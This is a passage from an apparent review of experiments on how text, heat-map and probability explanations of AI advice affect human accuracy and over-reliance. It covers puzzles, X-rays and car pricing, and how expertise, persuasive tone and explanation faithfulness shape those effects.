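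Cohen and colleagues found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people have to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students' accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students who saw the AI's answer alone and those who saw it with text, a heat map or probabilities. Students with text corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those with probabilities, though this difference narrowly missed significance. The text and the heat maps came from different AI models, so the experiment isn't a clean comparison of the two.

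In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation as text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that text works better when the problem is also in words. A student can compare each step of an argument directly with the passage, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into shapes. The two tasks also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and the students, so this is only one possible reason. It would fit the results of the quiz tournament, where explanations that cited specific clues were associated with better decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,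 too, participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation.

A chest X-ray falls between these tasks. A sentence about a cloudy area tells a doctor what to look for, but someone who isn't a radiologist may not be sure whether the area is cloudy. A heat map at least shows where to look. This could explain why text needed the heat map in the X-ray study, but nobody has tested it directly.

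### Expertise

Knowing the subject should make errors in an explanation easier to notice. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify bird species with an AI's help and gave some of them incorrect explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues report in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds.

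In the study of praise, text seems to have affected even trained tutors, who followed the AI less than other participants did. When the AI was wrong, the tutors' error rate was 66.0% with the label alone and 75.0% with text. For the other participants, it rose from 75.5% to 79.7%. The tutors' caution also made them less accurate overall, because they often overruled an AI that was usually right. Kayser and colleagues recruited people who could read an X-ray but might still want help, so their results may not apply to specialist radiologists.

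Expertise also affects how people rate text. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked AI experts and laypeople to compare a language model's explanations with ones from fixed templates. The experts rated the language model's explanations as less factually correct than the template ones, while the laypeople rated them as more correct. But raters within each group hardly agreed about factual correctness, so this is weak evidence that the experts were better at finding errors.

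### Assertive prose and agreeing sources

Kayser and colleagues suggest that text may lead to over-reliance because it is assertive or sounds human. Their experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of content, because the network learned both from radiologists. Feustel and colleagues summarise some evidence on human-like language from earlier work by He and others. Explanations in conversation improved understanding and trust compared with a dashboard, but risked increasing over-reliance.

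*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment on tone in which 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They saw an AI's prediction either alone or with a narrative explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Narratives increased how often people followed the AI but didn't significantly change their accuracy. Much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong.

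Only the neutral narratives produced a significant increase over the prediction alone. The effect weakened when narratives were written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because the exaggeration made people suspicious. If the same is true of X-rays, toning down the text wouldn't prevent over-reliance, since even a neutral sentence gives people a reason to agree.

People may also agree with an AI more readily when assessments from two sources match. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

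Participants in the car study ignored disagreements between explanations, which casts some doubt on the idea that doctors caught mistakes by comparing a text with a heat map. However, Chen and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Morrison's group in which people questioned the AI more when its visual and textual explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong in the same way, they could doubly mislead people. A disagreement over a price may also be harder to interpret than a bright patch in the wrong part of an X-ray.

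### Incorrect explanations and unfaithful ones

Most of these experiments concern whether an explanation is true of the case, or whether there is one at all. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports a fault-detection experiment in which highlighting had no significant effect on average, but whether it helped or hurt depended strongly on whether the AI and its highlighting were accurate. Baer and colleagues describe a study of architectural styles in which incorrect text explanations made people worse at the task, both with the AI and alone afterwards.

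A more faithful explanation could affect users differently from a more correct one. If the X-ray network suggested pneumonia because of a hospital's label, a faithful text would mention the label. A radiologist would probably rate that text as a poor explanation of pneumonia, but it would be an excellent reason to doubt the suggestion. A text about a cloudy area that really was there would get a higher rating and make the mistake harder to catch. Training the network to write medically correct text could therefore make its wrong suggestions more convincing. Kayser and colleagues found that, when the advice was wrong, participants given more correct explanations were less accurate.

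Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness directly, but only in heat maps. They call faithfulness "correctness", but measured it against the AI's rule rather than the facts of a case. A simulated AI sorted graphs into two classes according to one region of each graph. The 200 participants saw heat maps that overlapped that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on their group. After seeing the AI's answers for 20 practice graphs, they predicted its answers for 20 more. They couldn't rely on general knowledge, because the graphs didn't represent anything familiar.

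Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly faithful heat maps, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heat maps were perfectly faithful, so users' ratings would be least informative when an explanation was misleading.

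These results may not carry over to text. A heat map that covers 85% of the right region still shows roughly the right place, but a sentence that names the wrong cause may give the reader no help in finding the right one.
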